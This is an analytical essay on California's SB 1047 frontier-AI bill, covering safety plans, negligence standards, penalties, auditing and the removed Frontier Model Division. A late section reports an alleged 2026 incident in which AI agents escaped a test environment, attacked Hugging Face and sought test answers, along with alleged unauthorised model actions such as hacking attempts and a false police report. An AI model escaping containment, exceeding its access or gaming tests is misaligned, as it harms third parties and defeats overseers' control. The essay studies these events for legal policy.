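Greenblatt thought the exemption would be useful in practice, because developers behind the frontier could qualify their models for it by comparing them with stronger ones. He guessed that only about three organisations would be training frontier models and would have to follow the full precautions until they could test those models. He also expected that the first models above 10^26 FLOP would probably not be dangerous, in which case the exemption would have applied to many of the models that the bill otherwise covered.

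On 5 June, Wiener changed the test for the exemption from "reasonably exclude" to "reasonable assurance", the phrase the safety plan had already used in April. Under the new definition, this did not mean full or practical certainty. Two weeks later, the Assembly committee removed the exemption altogether. Its staff found it confusing to ask developers to assess a model before it existed. They also saw little sense in exempting some models from a bill that treated all models above a certain size as inherently risky.

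The staff's second reason is odd, because they conceded in the same analysis that models at the threshold might turn out to be harmless, and the exemption was a way to separate those models from the rest. Without it, every developer of a covered model, including companies well behind the leaders, had to write a plan and carry out a risk assessment. CalChamber had complained that the exemption was impossible to use, but Greenblatt thought removing it made compliance more expensive without making anyone safer.

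Before the August amendments, a developor's plan had to specify the tests that would show a model to be safe enough. Anthropic argued that no company could describe every pre-release test in reproducible detail before a training run that might last several months. The final text instead required the plan to include a testing procedure, and it moved the detailed records to the assessment before release.

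| | Text of 8 April 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Determine whether the model could be cleared as safe; if not, write a plan | Write a plan for every covered model |
| Ban on starting to train | Yes, if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | No separate ban, but a duty of reasonable care |
| Tests described in the plan | Specific tests and the results that would rule out danger | A testing procedure |
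| Outside guidance | Implement all of it | Consider it |
| Who saw the plan | The Frontier Model Division | The public and the attorney general, with redactions; the attorney general could request the full text |

Most of these changes made the bill lighter, but the first and last did not. The last required companies to show their plans to the public, which the April text had not done.

### Promises the companies had already made

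Several leading developers already had documents that resembled the bill's safety plan. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies said they would test their models for dangerous capabilities and strengthen their safeguards when a model crossed a threshold, though they set the thresholds differently. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish similar frameworks and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

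The Seoul promise on developing risky models was stricter than the final text of SB 1047, which did not ban such development outright. The bill also did not require companies to set capability thresholds in advance. But unlike the bill, the Seoul commitments included no deadline for reporting incidents to a government and no yearly statement signed by a senior officer.

Wiener relied on this resemblance when OpenAI opposed the bill in August, replying that it asked large labs to do "what they've already committed to doing" (quoted in PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*). Anthropic's letter is better evidence than Wiener's statement, because Anthropic did not support the bill when it wrote the letter. Anthropic called the bill's plans "broadly similar in spirit" to the companies' own frameworks. It had applied its own policy to two major product launches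 and found the burden reasonable for any company that could afford to train a covered model.

Anthropic still objected to making the plans enforceable in the form then proposed. Its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting the company's own voluntary policy, but the first launch under it exposed many ambiguities. A company can fix such problems in a voluntary policy by rewriting it. Under the July version of the bill, the state could have sued over an inadequate plan before any harm occurred, and Anthropic thought there was a substantial risk that officials would be wrong about which precautions worked. It compared the plans to "wet clay" and warned that the law could lock the industry into poor practices.

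A promise that a company can interpret and amend for itself is less of a burden than the same promise enforceable in court, which is a good reply to the claim that the bill merely codified existing promises. Lawyers would have read every sentence of a legally binding plan before the company published it, and would probably have advised the company to promise less. The bill addressed this by imposing a duty of reasonable care, which a company could not escape by writing a modest plan.

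The claim was also weaker for some companies than for others. Meta and xAI had made the Seoul promise but had not yet published frameworks when the Legislature voted, so the bill would have enforced their promise to write a plan rather than a plan they had already tested.

Supporters could answer that a voluntary promise is worth little if the company can drop it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic itself wrote that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. The companies' handling of their frameworks over the next two years gives some evidence for both sides.

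In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework and said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a main risk category. In September 2025, Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its list of dangerous capabilities. It also extended its framework to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to shut them down. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it could not ensure adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that one company's pause would do little good if its competitors continued.

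Google DeepMind's additions support Anthropic's earlier argument that companies were still learning what the plans should contain. The changes at OpenAI and Anthropic better support the case for the bill, because both companies cited competition as a reason for loosening a commitment, and no outsider could hold them to the old one.

SB 1047 would have allowed all these revisions, as long as the companies followed their own amendment procedures and published the new text within 30 days. It would not have let a company release an unreasonably dangerous model because a rival had done so. But a court judging reasonable care could have compared a company's plan with those of similar developers, so the legal standard might have become weaker if the whole industry had weakened its plans.

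In an August 2025 letter to California, OpenAI (2025) made a different argument. It said it intended to sign the European Union's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU's binding AI law. OpenAI wrote that the code already created requirements similar to many of those California was considering, and that the state should avoid duplicating them. A month later, California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

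## Reasonable care, lawsuits and penalties

Reasonable care became the standard in SB 1047 only in August 2024, six months after Wiener introduced the bill. Earlier versions used two stricter phrases, and much of the alarm about lawsuits and prison arose while those phrases were in the text.

### From the model to the developer's conduct

The bill's wording changed from "reasonably exclude", the spring test for clearing a model as safe, to "reasonable assurance" and then to "reasonable care". Anthropic described the July version as requiring enough testing to give reasonable assurance that a model would not cause a catastrophe. Accountants use "reasonable assurance" to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence that a company's accounts contain no serious errors, so critics who read the phrase as a guarantee of safety were exaggerating.

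Still, the first two phrases made compliance depend on what the developer could show about its model. Suppose a company runs good tests, and its experts still disagree about whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company has not excluded the danger, and it probably cannot give reasonable assurance either. Under "reasonable care", compliance depends on what the company does next. It might run more tests, filter requests about biological weapons or start with a few trusted customers, and a court would ask whether a sensible developer would have done more.

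Calvin gave a similar reason for the August change, saying that models can behave in unexpected ways and that developers cannot foresee every harm. A developer that took reasonable care would have met its duty even if its model later contributed to a disaster.

The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk fit this scheme less neatly, because that clause of the bill's final text did not mention care. Under a literal reading, a developer broke the ban if the risk was unreasonable, even if the developer had diligently concluded otherwise. The difference might have been small in practice, since courts usually judge a risk by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. In April, staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee had warned that so many of the bill's definitions and duties relied on reasonableness that people might struggle to interpret it. The August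 amendments added more references to reasonableness.

### The four parts of a negligence claim

A person who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused damage that the law compensates. Any of these can be difficult to prove in a case about AI. Suppose an attacker uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and injured patients sue the developer. The developer may argue that it had no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. To argue about breach, both sides will call experts on the tests and filters that a careful developer would have used. To prove causation, the patients have to show that the model made a real difference to the attack, and that the attacker's decision to commit a crime does not relieve the developer of responsibility.

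The patients could easily prove damage, but customers who lost only money would find it harder. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, raised this problem in a letter to Wiener. It pointed out that contracts govern most software use and that California courts bar some negligence claims for purely financial loss when a contract applies.

SB 1047 would have removed some of these obstacles for the attorney general. The bill itself imposed the duty, and it covered harms that a model "materially enabled" as well as those it caused. It did not give injured people a new right to sue, but they would have kept their ordinary claims. A violation of the bill could have helped them with those claims, because a California court can presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a safety law meant to prevent that kind of injury. The drafters seem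 to have had private cases in mind, because the March version required the planned Frontier Model Division to propose jury instructions for suits by people injured by a model's hazardous capability.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the loss (P) multiplied by its size (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. If the precaution only reduces the risk, P is the reduction in probability.

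A hypothetical developer could pay outside biologists $2 million to test its model. If the test and resulting fixes would cut the chance of a $500 million harm by 1 percentage point, they would save an expected $5 million, and reasonable care requires them. With a cut of only 0.1 percentage points, the expected saving would be $0.5 million, and the developer may skip them. The table adds two variations.

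| Burden of the precaution | Cut in probability | Size of the harm | Expected saving | Due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 1 point | $500 million | $5 million | Yes |
| $2 million | 0.1 points | $500 million | $0.5 million | No |
| $2 million | 0.1 points | $10 billion | $10 million | Yes |
| $22 million, including $20 million from a delayed release | 1 point | $500 million | $5 million | No |

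A $2 million test breaks even if it cuts the probability of a $500 million harm by 0.4 percentage points. No developer can measure the probability of a catastrophe that finely, and experts on AI risk disagree about it by much more than a factor of ten. The size of the harm is also disputable, because the bill included mass casualties without giving a number, and counting them would mean putting a price on lives.

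California judges tell jurors to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation, and jurors do not normally work through this formula. But the lawyers would have argued in its terms, and either side could have got the answer it wanted by choosing a suitable probability. A court would probably have learned more from examining how the developer arrived at its own estimate of that probability.

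### What a court would have considered

The August amendments directed courts towards that kind of evidence. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered four factors:

- **The quality of the safety plan.** This gave a developer a reason to write more than the minimum.
- **How faithfully the developer followed the plan.** On its own, this factor would have encouraged companies to promise little, but a weak plan would have counted against them under the previous one.
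- **Whether the plan, as written and carried out, was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models.** A company that had fallen behind would have had a reason to read its competitors' published plans and catch up.
- **The quality and rigour with which the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks.** Without this factor, a company might have preferred not to look, since a written warning from its own staff is strong evidence against it in court.

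The comparison with other developers was the closest thing the bill had to an industry standard, but it would have done little good if all of them were careless. Hand had also dealt with this problem, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, although anyone could buy one, and Hand held that a whole industry can lag behind what prudence requires. A California court could have reached the same conclusion about AI developers, because none of the bill's factors was conclusive, but it would have needed good evidence that a better precaution existed.

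### Penalties, damages and court orders

Only the attorney general could have sued a developer for breaking the bill's safety rules. The penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. The March version of the bill applied the same percentages to all development costs except labour, which could have made the penalties much larger.

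These limits depended on the cost of the model, not on the damage. For a first violation, a company whose $1 billion model injured one person could have faced a penalty of up to $100 million, while a company whose $100 million model caused $5 billion of damage could have faced at most $10 million. Damages would have been the greater threat to the second company, since the attorney general could also seek those and the bill did not cap them. The bill also allowed punitive damages, for which California law requires clear and convincing proof of malice, oppression or fraud.

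From August, the attorney general could seek these percentage penalties only if a developer's breach of its duties under the bill caused death, bodily injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to qualify as a critical harm.

Wiener (2024), the bill's author, had described its enforcement more narrowly. On 1 July, he wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred. Three weeks later, Anthropic read the bill as allowing large penalties even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic was almost certainly right, because Calvin later presented the requirement of harm or imminent risk as a concession to people worried about "premature enforcement", and that concession would have been unnecessary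 if Wiener's description had been accurate.

The final bill, however, gave courts more room to issue injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. In the March version, a court could issue them only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The final text dropped that condition, although it also stopped naming the shutdown or deletion of a model as possible orders. Calvin argued that developers had little to fear, because existing California law allows injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. But Anthropic (2024) wrote in a letter to Newsom on 21 August that the attorney general could still enforce the entire bill by injunction before any harm occurred, and called this "a vector for overreach".

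Anthropic's reading seems closer to California practice. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the state's supreme court held that when a public body sues under an ordinance that provides for injunctions, and will probably win, judges should presume that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant then has to show that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm. Courts have since applied this rule to state statutes. A developer that refused to publish its safety plan could probably have expected a court to order it to do so, even if nobody was in danger.

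### Perjury and the claim about jail

In its letter opposing the bill, Y Combinator claimed that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". It based this on the bill's requirement that developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in California. Wiener called the claim a scare tactic, because perjury requires a deliberate lie and an incorrect prediction is not one.

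Andreessen Horowitz conceded that he was "generally correct" but thought he had missed the difficulty. A senior officer would have to swear to matters of judgment, including the nature and size of the harms a model might cause and the risk that the safety plan would fail to prevent them. The firm argued that an officer who left out a terrible but unlikely outcome might face prosecution. It knew of no earlier law that made software developers swear to the risks of a product before putting it on the market.

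California's penal code gives this worry a little support. It treats an unqualified statement that a person does not know to be true the same as one the person knows to be false. An officer who swore without qualification that a model was harmless, not knowing whether it was, would have risked perjury. But an honest mistake was not perjury, and an officer could have presented an estimate as an estimate. Y Combinator's claim was therefore false even before the amendments.

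Andreessen Horowitz argued more convincingly that lawyers would tell officers to list every risk they could think of, making the certificates less informative as they got longer. The firm cited research on financial reporting that found more disclosure, above a certain level, was associated with worse decisions by analysts.

The August amendments removed the penalty of perjury, as Anthropic had also requested. Developers would instead submit statements of compliance to the attorney general, subject to the existing law on giving false documents to a public agency. After that, the bill created no new crime to support the claim that developers could go to jail. Developers still had an incentive to list every conceivable risk, because the signed statement had to assess the critical harms a model might cause, and the attorney general could use it in a civil case.

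### Anthropic's case for deterrence

Anthropic's letter of 23 July proposed the most developed alternative to the bill's enforcement system. The company objected to pre-harm enforcement, in which the state acts against a developer before any damage has occurred. Under its proposal, the state would act early only to make companies publish a plan, follow it and describe it honestly, or to address an imminent risk of catastrophe. If defects in a developer's plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model.

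The main argument was that developers understand their systems better than officials do, and that a company expecting to pay for a catastrophe has a reason to use that knowledge. Anthropic also hoped this approach would appeal to honest sceptics, who could decline "at their own peril" to guard against risks they did not believe in.

A laptop maker is not liable when a terrorist uses one of its machines to commit a crime. Anthropic argued that AI developers should be treated differently because they can in principle train a model to refuse, whereas a laptop maker has no realistic way to prevent such misuse, and that developers therefore have a duty to investigate dangerous uses and take reasonable measures against them. This argument is persuasive for a model that stays on the company's own servers, but less so for an open-weight model, because other people can remove the refusals.

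Lawmakers adopted much of Anthropic's proposal, including the limit on penalties and the use of the safety plan's quality as evidence of reasonable care. They also restricted penalties in one way Anthropic had not asked for. A company that published no safety plan would have owed none of the percentage penalties unless its failure caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic would have let the state enforce the duty to publish without waiting for either.

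### A vague standard and damages no company could pay

The economist Steven Shavell set out the trade-off between liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well when companies know more than regulators about the risks they create. Rules made in advance work better when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or might never be sued. Frontier AI seems to fit both descriptions, which may be why SB 1047 combined the two approaches.

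Andreessen Horowitz complained that nobody had agreed on how to measure AI safety, so neither developers nor auditors could know what the law required. This was a fair description of the field in 2024, but the complaint applied just as much to ordinary negligence law, which the bill's opponents were content to keep and which listed no factors for AI. Anthropic expected published safety plans to show what companies believed reasonable care was, and so to provide a standard over time. Vagueness is harder to defend when the state can go to court before an accident, because a judge then has to decide whether a precaution was necessary without having seen what happens without it.

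The threat of a lawsuit deters a company less when the damage it could cause exceeds its assets, a problem Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Take a hypothetical developer with $2 billion in assets and a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so a $10 million precaution that removed the risk would be well worth it. But the company cannot lose more than its $2 billion, so its own expected loss is only $2 million. If it thinks only of its own money, it will not spend the $10 million.

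The bill addressed one version of this problem. If related companies had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability, and that structure would frustrate recovery, a court would have had to disregard it and hold them all responsible. This would have stopped a rich parent company from using a subsidiary with no assets to avoid liability, but it would not have helped if the whole group had too little money.

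Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. An insurer that has to pay for accidents will charge careless companies more and will want to inspect them. Congress required nuclear reactor operators to carry insurance in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which also limited their liability. Insurers of AI developers would have few past losses to base premiums on, and a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurers too. SB 1047 did not require insurance, though Anthropic mentioned insurance regulation in its August letter as one of several possible ways to make safety plans effective.

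The law professor Gabriel Weil went much further than SB 1047 in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He doubted that negligence would be enough, because courts tend to ask whether the defendant skipped a particular precaution, and seldom whether it should have built the system at all. He proposed strict liability for training and deploying advanced AI, together with compulsory insurance. Strict liability would have given developers a reason to take precautions that no court would think to require, but it could also have bankrupted a company that did everything right. Weil also wanted punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to a disaster, so that a company would pay for the risk of a catastrophe before causing one whose damages it couldn't pay.

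The opposite objection was that existing law was already enough. Andreessen Horowitz noted that federal law already punishes people who make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. But those laws mainly deter attackers and do little to make developers test their models. Wiener himself told the firm that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, and that liability under the bill was "profoundly smaller" than under existing law. He was trying to reassure startups, but a sceptic could reasonably have asked why California then needed the bill. Anthropic gave a clearer answer, which was that the bill would mostly strengthen and clarify tort law for cases in which someone else misuses a model. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey of the RAND Corporation, a research institute,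 found that careless developers already faced substantial legal risk, but that there was considerable uncertainty about how courts would apply the old rules to AI.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Two years after the veto, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, a frontier developer, under laws much older than the bill. The case arose from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models. AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They gained access to five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for answers to the test.

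California Attorney General Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its first page. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The first page does not cite SB 53, the 2025 transparency law, which created no liability for the damage itself.

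The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and endangered the public by using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI learned of it only days later, when Hugging Face contacted the company. Foreseeability is central to negligence, but under the two laws the state does not have to prove what any particular victim lost.

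OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). On 22 November, Bonta defended the suit in his weekly newsletter, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The case was then six days old, and no court had ruled on its claims.

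The suit gives some support to those who thought existing law was sufficient. California could take a developer to court over careless testing without a special AI statute or $500 million of damage. Bonta is asking for much of what SB 1047 would have allowed, including orders to change how the company works. He also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are harder to predict than those in SB 1047. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the complaint names two OpenAI entities. According to Bonta, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But courts can also count each misleading statement, or each person who received one, as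 a violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related advertising law for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh.

The nuisance claim is uncertain too. California courts accepted a similar theory against lead paint makers in 2017, but Oklahoma's supreme court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer in 2021, and neither case involved software.

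SB 1047 would have made the most difference to what the attorney general knew. Bonta announced his investigation in September, about two months after the attack, and sent OpenAI a subpoena at the end of that month. He alleges that the company responded with public information, its own blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the bill had been law and the models were large enough to be covered, he could have demanded OpenAI's full safety plan and audit report at any time. OpenAI would also have had to report the attack within 72 hours of learning of it, if the attack demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

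Winning a case under SB 1047 might still have been difficult. The bill's ban on using an unreasonably dangerous model did not cover reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI was evaluating its models when the agents escaped. Bonta would have had to rely on the general duty of care and persuade a court that lax testing had created an unreasonable risk of harm far worse than the attack on Hugging Face.

Other plaintiffs are trying to extend existing law further. Four days before Bonta sued, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups filed their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups allege that several companies' models took unauthorised actions, including trying to hack a university library and making a false report to the Philadelphia police. Unlike the attorney general,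 private plaintiffs under this law have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice.

At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida's case, from June 2026, includes two counts of negligence and two of product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. SB 1047 would not have made an executive personally liable merely because the company's model caused harm. If the court treats ChatGPT as a product and finds it defective, OpenAI could be liable without proof that it was careless, which is a stricter rule than any version of SB 1047 contained.

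## The Frontier Model Division, its removal and the auditors that remained

Until August 2024, SB 1047 proposed a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, to help enforce the bill alongside the attorney general and the courts. The Division would have collected developers' certifications and issued guidance on safety. Critics called it a licensing agency, but supporters denied that the bill licensed anyone. The supporters were mostly right, though the critics had a good case for two weeks in the summer of 2024.

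### What a licensing agency would have done

The 2023 proposals for a federal AI agency show what real licensing would have involved. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI work above a certain level of capability. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which companies building models like GPT-4 would register with an independent oversight body. To be licensed, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants.

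Under a licensing system, a company has to apply and wait for permission, which officials can refuse or later withdraw. The power to refuse distinguishes a licence from ordinary regulations, many of which also include forms, fees and safety conditions.

### The Division's powers from April to August

The Division changed a lot over four months, as the following versions of the bill show.

| | 8 April | 20 June | 3 July | Final text |
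|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who received certifications | The Division | The Division | The Division | The attorney general, as "statements of compliance" |
| State guidance on safety | Plans had to meet it | Developers had to consider it | Developers had to consider it | Developers had to consider it |
| Fees | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Advice to the attorney general on violations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No such duty |
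| Auditors | Voluntary accreditation | Accredited auditor's certificate needed before release, from 2028 | Yearly audit from 2028, with non-binding guidance for auditors | Yearly audit from 2026, with binding rules for auditors |
| Power to change the FLOP thresholds | No | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, from 2027 | Government Operations Agency, from 2027 |
| Supervision | Department of Technology | Five-member board | Five-member board | Nine-member board |

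Certification, the part of the bill that looked most like a licence application, worked more like a tax return. The developer wrote its own certification and submitted it, and the state might dispute it later. Under the California Legislature's text of 8 April, the Division would review the annual certifications and publish a summary of its findings. No clause allowed it to reject a certification, and a developer did not have to wait for a reply before training or releasing a model.

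The National Venture Capital Association, a trade group for investors in startups, thought the duty was more coercive than that. Quoting the spring wording, NVCA (2024) warned that a company that failed to certify its model to the Division could face heavy fines, possible imprisonment and the use of a "kill switch". Only a court could have imposed these penalties, but a company deciding whether to train a model would have worried about them no matter who imposed them.

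The Division's guidance power in the April version of the bill gave the critics better evidence. A developer that could not clear its model as safe had to follow all the guidance the bill recognised, including the Division's, and its safety plan had to meet any further criteria the Division set. The Division could also make a clearance harder to rely on, because a developer that had overlooked a foreseeable risk lost the clearance's protection, and any risk the Division had already identified counted as foreseeable.

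The April text also said the attorney general "shall" sue if there was reasonable cause to believe someone was breaking the law. So the Division could have written a requirement, seen from a company's certification that it had not complied, and advised the attorney general, who would then have had to sue. Few companies would have ignored such an office. Even so, a company that heard nothing from the Division could go ahead, whereas under a licensing system it would have had to wait for approval.

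By 20 June, the attorney general "may" sue, and developers only had to consider the guidance.

The Division could charge developers a fee for filing a certification, but the fee did not buy permission to do anything. The Division could charge only enough to cover its reasonable costs, and it could not spend the money until the Legislature appropriated it. The coalition letter published by the R Street Institute objected that paying for the Division and following guidance from several sources would be expensive and might drive companies out of California. That complaint about cost may have been fair.

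The Division's other duties resembled licensing even less. It would have published anonymised reports of safety incidents, set up a committee on open-source AI, and advised on when the governor might be justified in proclaiming an AI emergency.

### Two weeks of something close to a licence

The critics' best evidence that SB 1047 was heavy regulation came from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which was also the committee that most firmly denied it. Under earlier drafts, the Frontier Model Division would have accredited auditors, but developers did not have to hire them. In its June analysis, the committee proposed amendments requiring developers, from 1 January 2028, to obtain a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing a covered model.

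Lawmakers adopted this proposal, and it appeared in the print of 20 June. The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved further amendments on 2 July, according to the bill history on FastDemocracy. The California Legislature's print of 3 July removed the accreditation scheme and the compulsory certificate, which had been in the bill for 13 days. It instead required a yearly audit that did not have to come before release.

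If the June text had become law, a company that finished training a model in March 2028 could not have legally sold access to it in April unless an auditor had certified that the company was meeting its duties under the bill. Those duties included not releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so an auditor who thought the company's tests were too weak could have held up the release.

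The European Union regulates many medical devices in a similar way. Manufacturers cannot sell the riskier devices until a notified body, a private organisation designated by a government, has certified them. The certificate is in practice permission to sell, even though a private body grants it.

The June scheme was still weaker than the federal proposals. If one auditor refused a certificate, the company could have tried another, and the bill gave the Division no power to revoke a certificate. A company also did not need a certificate to train a model, so it's fair to call the scheme licensing by proxy for releases only.

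The committee's staff did not explain why a compulsory certificate from a state-accredited auditor fell outside "a state-sponsored licensing regime". They could have answered that no state official would judge the model. But they wrote that the amendments would let the Division decide which companies the bill covered and how strictly to enforce it. The staff proposed a supervisory board because of this power, which was considerable for an office that supporters presented as a light administrative body.

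Wiener had said in May that he personally rejected requiring a state licence before release. The certificate's quick removal fits that account, and no later version of the bill restored the certificate.

### Whether the Division would have grown

Some critics worried less about the Division's first powers than about how far its reach might grow. In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz focused on the power to change the thresholds starting in 2027. It argued that the bill put no "requirements or guardrails" on this power, and that the Division would increasingly regulate startups.

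The committee's amendments required the thresholds to reflect scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and to cover the models that posed the greatest risk. The Division also had to consider federal thresholds and comments from industry, academics and open-source developers, and it could not change the $100 million floor for newly trained models. The staff expected that the Division might need to raise the FLOP threshold, partly to avoid being overwhelmed with paperwork about harmless models.

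But the firm was right about fine-tuning, because in July the fine-tuning threshold still had no dollar floor. Suppose the Division had lowered that threshold from 3 × 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP. If 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million, a startup could have reached the new threshold by spending $1 million on fine-tuning someone else's covered model. It would then have had to write a safety plan and hire an auditor. The $10 million floor added in August ruled this out.

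One later change instead gave officials slightly more room to lower the FLOP thresholds, though they still could not lower the dollar ones. The final text required the state to cover models that posed "significant risk", whereas the June wording had referred to those posing the greatest risk.

### Why the Division went

Anthropic made the fullest case for removing the Division in its letter of 23 July. It argued that the bill needed a new office because the state would be able to penalise companies for inadequate precautions before any harm occurred, and somebody would have to define adequate ones. The Division would have had to do this in a field without established best practices, and Anthropic pointed out that the new office had no experience of building frontier models. Depending on the Division's opinions or political agenda, its decisions might have harmed startups and independent developers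 as well as the large labs.

Anthropic wanted the state to stop judging the content of safety plans in advance. It argued that this change would make the Division unnecessary.

This argument works well for the guidance and certifications, but less well for some other tasks. Somebody still had to update the thresholds, and Anthropic proposed giving that job to the Government Operations Agency, which would be able only to raise them. Publishing anonymised incident reports did not depend on pre-harm enforcement either, and could have helped developers learn from one another's mistakes.

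The point about experience is also weaker than it looks, because a new office can hire experienced people. Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023, recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind within its first year. California might have struggled to match those companies' salaries, but the bill's alternative was to give the work to an agency with even less claim to AI expertise.

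Wiener removed the Division in the amendments of 15 August. Calvin attributed the change to stakeholders' worries about "excessive institutional overhead", a milder complaint than Anthropic's. He said the Division's three most important responsibilities would move to the Government Operations Agency, an existing body whose departments handle matters such as state purchasing, personnel and technology. The agency would update the FLOP thresholds, issue safety guidance and write the rules for audits.

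The statements of compliance and the incident reports would have gone to the attorney general instead. Along with the fees, the amendments removed the duty to publish anonymised incident reports, so the public might never have heard about a reported incident. The Division would also have drafted jury instructions, and the list of factors for them largely survived in the bill's new test of reasonable care.

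Opponents got the Division removed, but the final text gave the state more power over audits. The Division could only have issued guidance for auditors, whereas the Government Operations Agency would have had to write binding regulations. The final text also moved the start of compulsory audits from 2028 to 2026.

### The board that stayed

Tech Policy Press described the August change as scrapping a proposed regulatory body. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in a later analysis that SB 1047 would have created "a new state agency", meaning the Board of Frontier Models. Both descriptions are defensible, because the Division was gone but the board meant to supervise it had grown from five members to nine.

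The June version of the board had one member each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, all chosen by the governor, plus one member chosen by each house's leadership. Under the California Legislature's final text, the nine seats were:

- five for the governor to fill, subject to Senate confirmation: one person from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and experts in AI safety, in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
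- two for academics with expertise in AI, chosen by the Speaker of the Assembly;
- two for the Senate Rules Committee to fill, with no set background.

The board had to approve the agency's regulations and guidance before they took effect. It had no say over individual models, so it could not have worked as a licensing authority.

To protect the board from outside influence, the final text barred members from taking instructions from anyone or having a financial interest in a company the board regulated. This might have made the industry seat hard to fill, since many people in the AI industry own shares in a large developer or work for one. But whoever appointed a member could dismiss them for any reason. A governor who disliked a proposed audit rule could have dismissed five of the nine people voting on it, so Anthropic's worry about political agendas still applied after the Division was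 removed.

### One audit from start to finish

A company that released a covered model in March 2026 would have had to hire an outside auditor that year. The final text required an independent audit consistent with best practices for auditors, but it set no qualifications for them and no longer had the state accredit them. The agency's binding rules were not due until 1 January 2027. In the first year, then, the company might have been free to choose a firm that also sold it consulting services, unless best practice ruled that out.

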